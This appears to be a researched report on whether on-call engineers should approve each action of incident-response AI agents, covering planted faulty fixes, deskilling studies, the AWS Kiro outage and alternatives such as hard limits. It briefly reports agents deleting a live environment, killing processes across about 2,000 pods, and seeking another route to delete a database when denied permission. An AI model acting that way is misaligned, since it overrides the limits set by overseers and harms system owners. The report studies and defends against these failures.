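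A small number of planted faulty fixes is much less useful for detecting changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share that approvers catch, a team would need about 93 planted fixes before the change and 93 after it, which would take more than three years of live testing. Drills are better suited to comparing two designs of the approval message. If six engineers each judged ten faulty and ten sound proposals, spending ten minutes on each, they would produce 60 answers on faulty fixes in under four hours. Those answers would give somewhat less information than 60 independent ones, because the engineers judge the same cases.

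Results for individuals are close to meaningless. If six engineers share 30 plants, each sees five, and the true catch rate of someone who catches four could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of airport screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reliability reached 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, at about 100 plants per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person, took an average of 214. Screeners at that airport saw an average of 345 plants in six months. An engineer who sees five in six months would need ten years to reach 100.

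### Objections from the people on call

Engineers could reasonably object to fake proposals in the middle of an outage. In Hossain's experiment, the median decision with the fullest screen took 33 seconds. During a total outage, that is about 13% of a month's allowed downtime at 99.99% availability. Measuring approvers doesn't justify prolonging an outage, so the team should ban fake proposals whenever customers are affected. It also shouldn't wake anyone just to answer one. These rules leave a real gap, because the most stressful decisions are then tested only in drills.

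Trust is harder to protect, because an engineer who suspects a test may refuse a sound fix or take a genuine warning less seriously. The team should announce the scheme and say roughly how many plants to expect and where they will never appear. The screeners in Buser's study knew that the airport was monitoring them with planted images, and their scores still predicted how they did on the covert tests. The team should also watch whether refusals of sound fixes rise after the scheme begins, and go back to drills if the increase outweighs the scheme's value.

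Managers may be tempted to use the scores for discipline. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Even without individual penalties, the people running a test may want it to go well. GAO (2016), the US government's audit office, reported on covert tests at 40 airports, run first by local Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff and then by an outside contractor. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. The TSA was still looking for the causes, but said the first results seemed to confirm its concern that staff hadn't kept the tests secret.

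Someone outside the rota should therefore choose the plants. Each engineer can see their own misses, but managers should see only the team's total, because five plants are too few to judge anyone. The person in charge should also report how many plants went out, since a team will have no misses if the test has stopped running. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no planted-image results in fiscal year 2013. The TSA attributed this partly to new X-ray machines on which it had switched off image planting.

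Engineers may also learn to recognise the planted fixes. At Buser's airport, the average score rose over the four years, even though staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Screeners may have improved, or they may have come to know the images, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. It is also hard to tell screeners apart when their scores are near the maximum, so Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

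A team that uses five plants a month can use each one only once, which makes engineers much less likely to recognize them. After each reveal, it can ask the engineer whether they suspected a test and what gave it away. If engineers reject a plant because the message arrived a second late or used an odd phrase, the team shouldn't count that as a catch. The team should also compare the catch rate on plants with the record on real faults found later. If approvers catch 70% of the plants but let through most of the faults found in the weekly sample, the plants are too easy.

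GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that the TSA concluded from its own data in 2017 that planted images were effective at keeping screeners vigilant but a poor basis for designing training, because the machines add threats to bags at random. An operations team chooses which faults to plant, so it can record whether each miss involved a wrong target, bad timing or an outdated graph. With 30 planted faults, it will have about ten of each kind, which is enough to notice a kind that nobody catches but too few to rank the others by how often approvers miss them.

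## What happens to engineers' skill when agents resolve most incidents?

Engineers who rarely diagnose incidents by hand may lose the knowledge they need to reject a wrong diagnosis, and new engineers may never acquire it. The evidence is stronger for the risk to new engineers, because in randomised experiments people who had AI help while learning often learned less. The evidence that experienced people lose skill is mixed. Nearly all the evidence on both risks comes from pilots, doctors, students and programmers, because measurements from on-call teams are hard to find.

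### Why better automation needs better people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about industrial plants, explains how automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation.

Experienced operators may lose their skill after enough time spent only watching. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because it seldom needs a person.

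She also noticed that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken to approve a restart hasn't had time to get a feel for the system.

Judging a proposed fix takes diagnostic skill, even when the agent has already done the diagnosis. To reject the prod-api restart, the engineer has to know how a memory leak usually develops. Otherwise, the sudden climb at 1:30 won't look suspicious and the agent's three lines of evidence will look complete. Engineers learn how leaks develop by tracing memory problems themselves.

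In signal detection terms, losing skill means losing sensitivity. The ideal approver from the discussion of rare mistakes, who has a sensitivity of 2 and treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally bad, stops about three of the 10 faulty proposals among 200. With a sensitivity of 1.5, that approver would stop about one. An approver who treated a wrong approval as 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal would still stop about eight at the lower sensitivity, but would refuse about 45 sound fixes instead of 31.

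### Pilots who noticed a fault and didn't follow it up

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off.

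The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Others set the wrong course, descended too low or flew the wrong heading.

Another test was closer to reviewing a diagnosis. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and made the pilot's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with the other altimeters, which were working. The other five all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An engineer could likewise notice that the abrupt climb in memory is odd and still not open the list of changed settings.

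The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same test years earlier and there was no comparison group that flew mostly by hand. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). That may mean that following what the automation does preserves the skill, or only that some pilots are more attentive than others.

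### Doctors with and without the AI

Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies, then switched it on or off at random depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

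*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Its detection rates are the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

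| Share of examinations with a find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors did not perform significantly worse after the AI was removed, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points.

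The Polish result may not be due to lost skill. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its cancer screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the research, notes that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the analysis couldn't correct for. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although that difference could be chance. If the AI helps as much as earlier trials suggest, something other than lost skill had probably changed as well.

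Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the decline may reflect a temporary habit that disappears once people know they are on their own. On-call engineers are like the Polish doctors. They have an agent on most nights and have to manage without it when it fails, perhaps because the same outage has cut it off.

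*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified the Polish research as the only direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

### Learning with the answer already there

In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The 52 engineers took a quiz afterwards, and the average score was 50% with AI and 67% without (Techzine, *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*). Most of the engineers were junior, and the group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, which wasn't a significant difference (*Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review).

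Anthropic, which ran the trial, sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. It noted that people will need these skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. But the engineers took the quiz right after the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would close with months of work.

Good results with AI can hide poor learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a school trial in which about a thousand mathematics students did 48% better on practice problems with a plain GPT-4 tutor but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A team that judges new engineers by how quickly they close incidents with the agent's help could likewise overestimate how much they have learned.

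Weaker evidence points in the same direction. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Users who showed signs of using AI in place of practice tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to elite contest teams. They may be an exception because strong programmers use AI differently, or because the contests select people who have kept practising.

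New engineers are therefore the clearer concern. A team may not notice for years that they haven't learned to diagnose by hand, because its senior staff learned before the agent arrived. Bainbridge reported the same worry about the automated plants of her day, which former manual operators were running with skills that later generations wouldn't have.

### Can agents teach?

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI to take on work they couldn't do before. Some had learned new skills with AI and written down knowledge they used to keep in their heads so that AI could use it. Writing knowledge down might also help an operations team, since a note on how prod-api fails helps new engineers as well as the agent. But these are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI, and doing new work with help doesn't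 show that someone could do it alone.

The kind of help AI gives seems to affect how much people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* counts three randomised experiments that varied the kind of AI assistance, with both positive and negative effects on learning. It points out that any company can add instructions and guardrails to an existing model. For example, an incident agent could give a new engineer hints in the daytime and hold back the diagnosis. The Norwegian AI only marked suspected polyps. Its less experienced users found more polyps while they had it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they were no better without it afterwards than they had been at the start.

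A second argument for agents is that they free engineers for deeper work. A ninth restart of the same service probably does teach very little, and an engineer who sleeps through it is fresher the next day, but people don't necessarily spend the freed time on deeper work. One stated purpose of cockpit automation is to let pilots concentrate on the progress of the flight. When Casner and colleagues asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand from basic instruments. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026), programmers report that with AI they read less documentation and spend less effort breaking problems into parts. A team that wants engineers to use the time to find the cause of a leak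 will probably have to schedule that work.

### What on-call teams can tell so far

Kalache (2026), a former LinkedIn SRE who now works at the incident-management company Rootly, argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that routine incidents are how engineers safely develop an intuition for how their systems fail. He predicts that agents will shorten the average repair but that complex incidents will take much longer, because the engineers who take over will be out of practice. He has no data for this, and Rootly has helped develop an incident simulator that would give engineers that practice.

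If he is right, the usual measures would not show it. Suppose a team has 95 routine incidents that take 20 minutes each and five hard ones that take two hours each. An agent cuts the routine ones to five minutes, but the hard ones now take four hours. Average repair time falls from 25 minutes to about 17, even though the hard incidents last twice as long.

Measuring resolution time separately for incidents that people resolve wouldn't show whether engineers have lost skill. The agent takes the easy incidents, so the harder ones left would take longer even if engineers' skill hadn't changed. A fairer test would give engineers comparable drills without the agent every six months and record how often they find the cause and how long it takes.

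Teams can also count how many incidents each engineer diagnoses by hand. The eight Amazon engineers who tried a runbook agent for 17 weeks handled an average of 29 incidents each. If an agent had resolved 80% of those without them, each would have diagnosed about six, or one every three weeks. An engineer who joined that summer could have finished a first season on call having seen very few kinds of failure.

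### Keeping engineers in practice

Airlines regularly send pilots back to simulators. Kalache cites the US rule that captains must have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months. But practice doesn't always help. Seven of the pilots in the 747 experiment said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline, and they did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

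Drills with injected faults should therefore vary the cause. If every memory drill turns out to be a leak, engineers will learn to answer "leak". Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of set responses. For an on-call team, one such strategy is to check what changed around the time the trouble began. She also noted that a crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but people need a dynamic one to learn faults that show up as changes over time. A drill on prod-api would need a memory graph that climbs as the engineer watches, which takes more work to build than a screenshot.

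In the simulator that Rootly developed with Uptime Labs, engineers respond to a pretend shop outage while language models play colleagues in the chat. Kalache says the simulation feels real, but he gives no measurements of whether people handle later incidents better.

A team can also run some shifts without the agent. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. The Polish centres had days without AI, but detection on those days still fell, so occasional shifts without the agent may not be enough to preserve skill. They also take time, since Yildiz estimated that diagnosis by hand takes 10 to 45 minutes. A team would do well to limit them to daytime alerts that aren't affecting customers. The agent can still investigate in the background, with its findings hidden unless the problem gets worse.

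Engineers can get some of the same practice by writing down a diagnosis before they see the agent's. Comparing the two gives them quick feedback, which Bainbridge says is how knowledge grows. Wherever possible, they should compare their diagnosis with the confirmed cause instead, because they would learn the wrong lesson if the agent was wrong. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Writing down a diagnosis first could add work in the same way.

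Reviewing past cases takes the least effort, but it's easy to do badly. Kalache thinks engineers can learn something when an agent explains its steps, but that watching is no substitute for practice. Bainbridge expected people to understand and remember little from classroom teaching without exercises. In a better review, engineers would see the graphs and logs as they stood at 3:47 and commit to a cause before learning about the changed setting. The best cases to use are the ones the agent resolved alone, since nobody on the team has worked on them. Somebody has to save the data before the monitoring system deletes it, and check that the agent recorded the right cause.

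No trial seems to have compared these methods for on-call engineers. Each month, a two-hour drill and an hour of past cases would take a team of six 18 hours, plus preparation. In the earlier budget example, 140 proposals a month ran without approval. If each replaced one diagnosis by hand, the agent would save between 23 and 105 hours a month, so practice would use most of the saving at the low end and about a sixth at the high end. If the team doesn't have time for everybody to practice, new engineers should come first. They should also diagnose many real incidents by hand before they start approving the agent's fixes.

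## Should per-action human approval be kept, changed or dropped?

Most teams should change per-action approval. Human approval is worth the wait for the few fixes that could do lasting damage, and other controls suit the rest better. Those who have taken public positions mostly agree that a person must answer for what the agent does, but that people can't usefully approve every action. They disagree about what people should do instead.

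### The case against asking every time

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He bases this on the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes standard practice. For example, a new nurse responds to every alarm, but becomes less careful after weeks of false ones and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who keep approving an agent's actions to become careless in the same way, and said "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

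Brandwine assumes that a gate protects a service only while the approver examines each request, that people stop examining requests when they keep turning out fine, and that agents send many requests. Evidence on repetition, such as the three-week phone experiment, supports the second assumption. The third fits coding agents better than incident agents, which make far fewer requests. Brandwine offered no figures.

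Amazon also sells an agent that works the way Brandwine criticises. AWS's DevOps Agent needs an operator's approval for every directed action. The two positions may be compatible, because Brandwine was describing how Amazon governs agents in its own systems, whereas AWS's customers own the accounts that the DevOps Agent changes. A supplier has good reason to want explicit consent before changing a customer's account.

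The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also moves away from requiring approval for every action. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that people can't approve each step as agents carry out longer chains of actions, and that per-action oversight is "already showing strain". They want people to decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is, and to approve fewer actions once an agent has proved reliable. They cite Singapore government guidance that names four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries the user has set.

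Much of the evidence of strain that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic, which sell agents and benefit when customers accept fewer interruptions. This is a minor worry because the experiments on warnings support the same conclusion. A bigger worry for on-call teams is that these triggers can miss a wrong diagnosis. The mistaken restart of prod-api looks routine and low-stakes, so it would reach a person only if the team counted a restart as irreversible, and most teams probably wouldn't.

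### The case for changing the approver's job

Mitchell and colleagues agree that oversight of agents is failing, but they want to repair it. They argue that reliable oversight takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the work, and that prolonged use of agents wears all of these down, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say developers and employers could counteract this but mostly don't, and should build pauses for thought into the software and give overseers breaks, rotations and regular work without AI.

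The evidence that experienced people lose skill is mixed, and there is even less evidence that these measures would restore good oversight. Mitchell and colleagues list mechanisms, some of them new proposals, and ask other researchers to evaluate them. Several of these mechanisms also need more staff than an on-call rota has at night, when there may be nobody to rotate with.

One item on their list is that the overseer should not benefit from approving the AI's output. On-call approval fails this requirement, because the engineer who opens the prod-api proposal at 3:51 a.m. can go back to bed after approving it. A company with staff in several time zones could send serious proposals to an engineer for whom it is already daytime, but a small company can't.

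Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. They say the argument that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to remove all oversight, but a team that wants to drop approval for one kind of restart doesn't need a perfectly aligned agent. It only needs the agent's unreviewed mistakes to do less harm than waiting for approval would.

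### Would people check a rare, serious request?

Anthropic has automated most approvals in Claude Code, and in October 2026 it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That review will be a strong safeguard only if people check rare, serious requests much better than Anthropic's testers checked routine prompts.

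Anthropic planted only one command per tester, and it was clearly dangerous, but it appeared in the same kind of prompt as dozens of harmless ones. The 13.6% catch rate therefore measures how people treat a serious request that looks routine, not how they would treat one that arrives alone and looks different. They might be more careful with that kind of request, because Claude Code users refuse plans far more often than single commands, and in the Batman experiment the habit of clicking spread mainly to warnings that looked like the routine notice.

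If approval requests were rarer, people would still miss faults for other reasons. Suppose a team sends its approver only the five most damaging proposals a month, and 5% of them are faulty, the same share as before. The approver would see a faulty one about every four months, so the low-prevalence effect would be just as strong. Automation bias doesn't need repetition either, since the radiologists followed wrong suggestions within 50 mammograms. And an engineer who has just woken up is groggy whatever the request.

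The results on routine prompts don't prove that people would handle serious requests just as badly, but they are no reason to expect careful review. Approval may still be worth requiring for the most damaging fixes, even if people review them poorly. By the earlier break-even calculation, an approver who catches only 13.6% of faulty fixes is worth a six-minute wait if a faulty fix costs $5 million, but not if it costs $500,000.

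That approver would also let through about six of every seven faulty $5 million fixes, so the team would need another safeguard alongside the person, possibly an automated check. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example to promote the classifier, but it is the kind of operations mistake that an on-call team fears most.

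### A 13-hour outage and two accounts of it

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Four people told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

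Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder reported that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool, and Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false".

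The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, and Amazon explained why it was able to do it. Neither makes clear whether an engineer saw and approved a request to delete the environment. If someone did, an approval gate failed on a very serious request. If the engineer had configured Kiro to act without asking, the deletion never went through an approval gate. The lesson for other teams depends on which happened, and the phrase "let Kiro make changes" fits both.

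Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. This means a second person reviews the access, but not necessarily each action. A block on deletions, like those Microsoft and AWS have built into their incident agents, would have stopped the agent whether or not anyone was paying attention. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a critical commentary, noted that peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off by the thousands.

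A few weeks after the newspaper's report, several outages hit Amazon's shopping site. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was removed before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (quoted in Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*).

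Blocking the agent would have achieved nothing there, because it only gave advice and a person acted on it. Amazon responded by adding reviews of AI-assisted changes by senior engineers. That might work if the reviewer checks where the advice came from, though it runs counter to Brandwine's argument.

### What an approval is for besides catching mistakes

Approval is also a form of consent. The agent changes a system that belongs to someone, and the owner may reasonably want to be asked even if they would always agree. But people can consent only to what they understand, so an engineer who approves an unreadable chain of commands has given little consent.

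Approval also leaves a record, which helps people reconstruct an incident afterwards. Bengio and colleagues found that the major agent platforms require an agent to pause before a consequential action and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

Many companies also want a named person who will answer for the result. Brandwine's alternative, "accountability end to end", provides this without approvals. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the log records the person it acted for. If its script causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible, The Next Web reports. An owner can also consent to a class of actions by agreeing to a rule in advance. Accountability is therefore a good reason to have owners and logs, but a weak reason to wake someone to approve an action.

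Per-action approval can put responsibility on the wrong person. The on-call engineer usually didn't choose the agent, set its permissions or decide what its message would leave out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. IBM has similarly warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

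Critics objected to Amazon's account of the Cost Explorer outage as user error. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake but pointed out that an agent had made this one. Last Week in AWS accused the company of working harder to defend AI's reputation than its engineers'. "User error" is a poor description if the organisation made it easy for one engineer to give an agent that much power, even though someone did configure the access wrongly and the agent could delete only what its permissions allowed.

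In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, having real control over it, and being able to intervene in time. These conditions help us judge whether blaming the approver would be fair. The engineer at 3:51 can intervene in time, because nothing happens until they press a button, but they see little of the investigation and can only approve or reject the fix. If the restart goes wrong, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the arrangement.

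Approval has a practical benefit that a log lacks, because an engineer who approved a restart at 3:51 knows about it when the alert returns soon after six. A team that drops approval should therefore have the next alert list everything the agent has recently done to the service.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system. The Act requires human confirmation of individual results only for certain remote biometric identification systems, and normally two people must confirm each result.

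An Approve button therefore isn't enough for compliance if the person pressing it can't interpret what they see. A system that acts without approval can still comply with the article if people can monitor it, stop it and reverse its actions.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

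Most incident agents probably fall outside them anyway. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III's infrastructure category covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure physically or protect people and property, and mentions fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An agent that restarts a shop's prod-api does neither, though one that a power company buys to keep its grid safe might qualify.

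A company can't take such a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human approver. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's draft guidelines base the classification on the system's intended purpose, whether or not people are involved.

### Limits, staged rollouts and reviews afterwards

Hard limits work even when no one is available to review an agent's actions. The Next Web reports that Amazon uses fixed rules that forbid destructive actions, a cap on each agent's permissions, and narrower permissions that software generates for each task. These controls aren't foolproof. Brandwine described agents that were asked to upgrade a database, fixated on deleting and recreating it, and looked for another route when they lacked permission. He said that explaining why the action was forbidden produced "dramatically better results", but again gave no figures.

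A limit also blocks only the actions somebody thought to forbid, and people can set it wrongly, as happened with the engineer's unexpectedly broad permissions. But people set limits during working hours, when a colleague can check them before an incident begins.

In a staged rollout, the agent applies a fix to a small part of the service, and software reverses it if the measurements get worse. Suppose prod-api runs as 20 copies and the agent tries a new setting on one of them for five minutes. If the setting breaks that copy, 5% of requests fail for five minutes, which is equivalent to 15 seconds of total outage. But if the whole service is already down and the fix is sound, the other 19 copies wait an extra five minutes. That adds the equivalent of 4.75 minutes of total outage, not much less than a six-minute wait for approval. The staged delay is more useful than the wait for approval,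 though, because the team learns what the fix does.

A short trial reveals only failures that appear quickly. If the agent restarted one copy of prod-api and the 1:25 settings change was the real cause, memory would climb by only about two percentage points in five minutes, which is easy to mistake for noise. Some fixes also can't be undone. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions so that people can undo each group at once, but this would not recover a queue of orders that a restart had deleted.

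Someone who reviews the agent's fixes the next day is awake and can see what happened to the service. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking the agent's summaries against the raw logs, which would show whether the agent left out anything important. Next-day review can't prevent the damage from the first faulty fix, so it suits actions where a team could tolerate one mistake.

| | Deleting a live environment | A faulty settings change | A restart based on a wrong diagnosis |
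|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Prevents it | Helps only if it covers that setting | No help, because the agent needs to restart services |
| Staged rollout | Little help, because rollback may have nothing to restore | Confines quick failures to a few customers | Confines the disruption, but may miss the wrong diagnosis |
| Review the next day | Too late | Prevents a repeat | Finds the real cause if the reviewer looks for it |
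| Approval beforehand | Works if the approver notices | Works if the approver sees the side effects | Works only if the approver looks beyond the message |

Approval is most useful for a fix that the team can't forbid and can't try out or undo. For example, restoring a database from last night's backup can rescue a company whose data is corrupt, but it also erases everything customers have done since the backup. A team should rarely need such a fix, so it can reasonably wake two people and give them time to review it.
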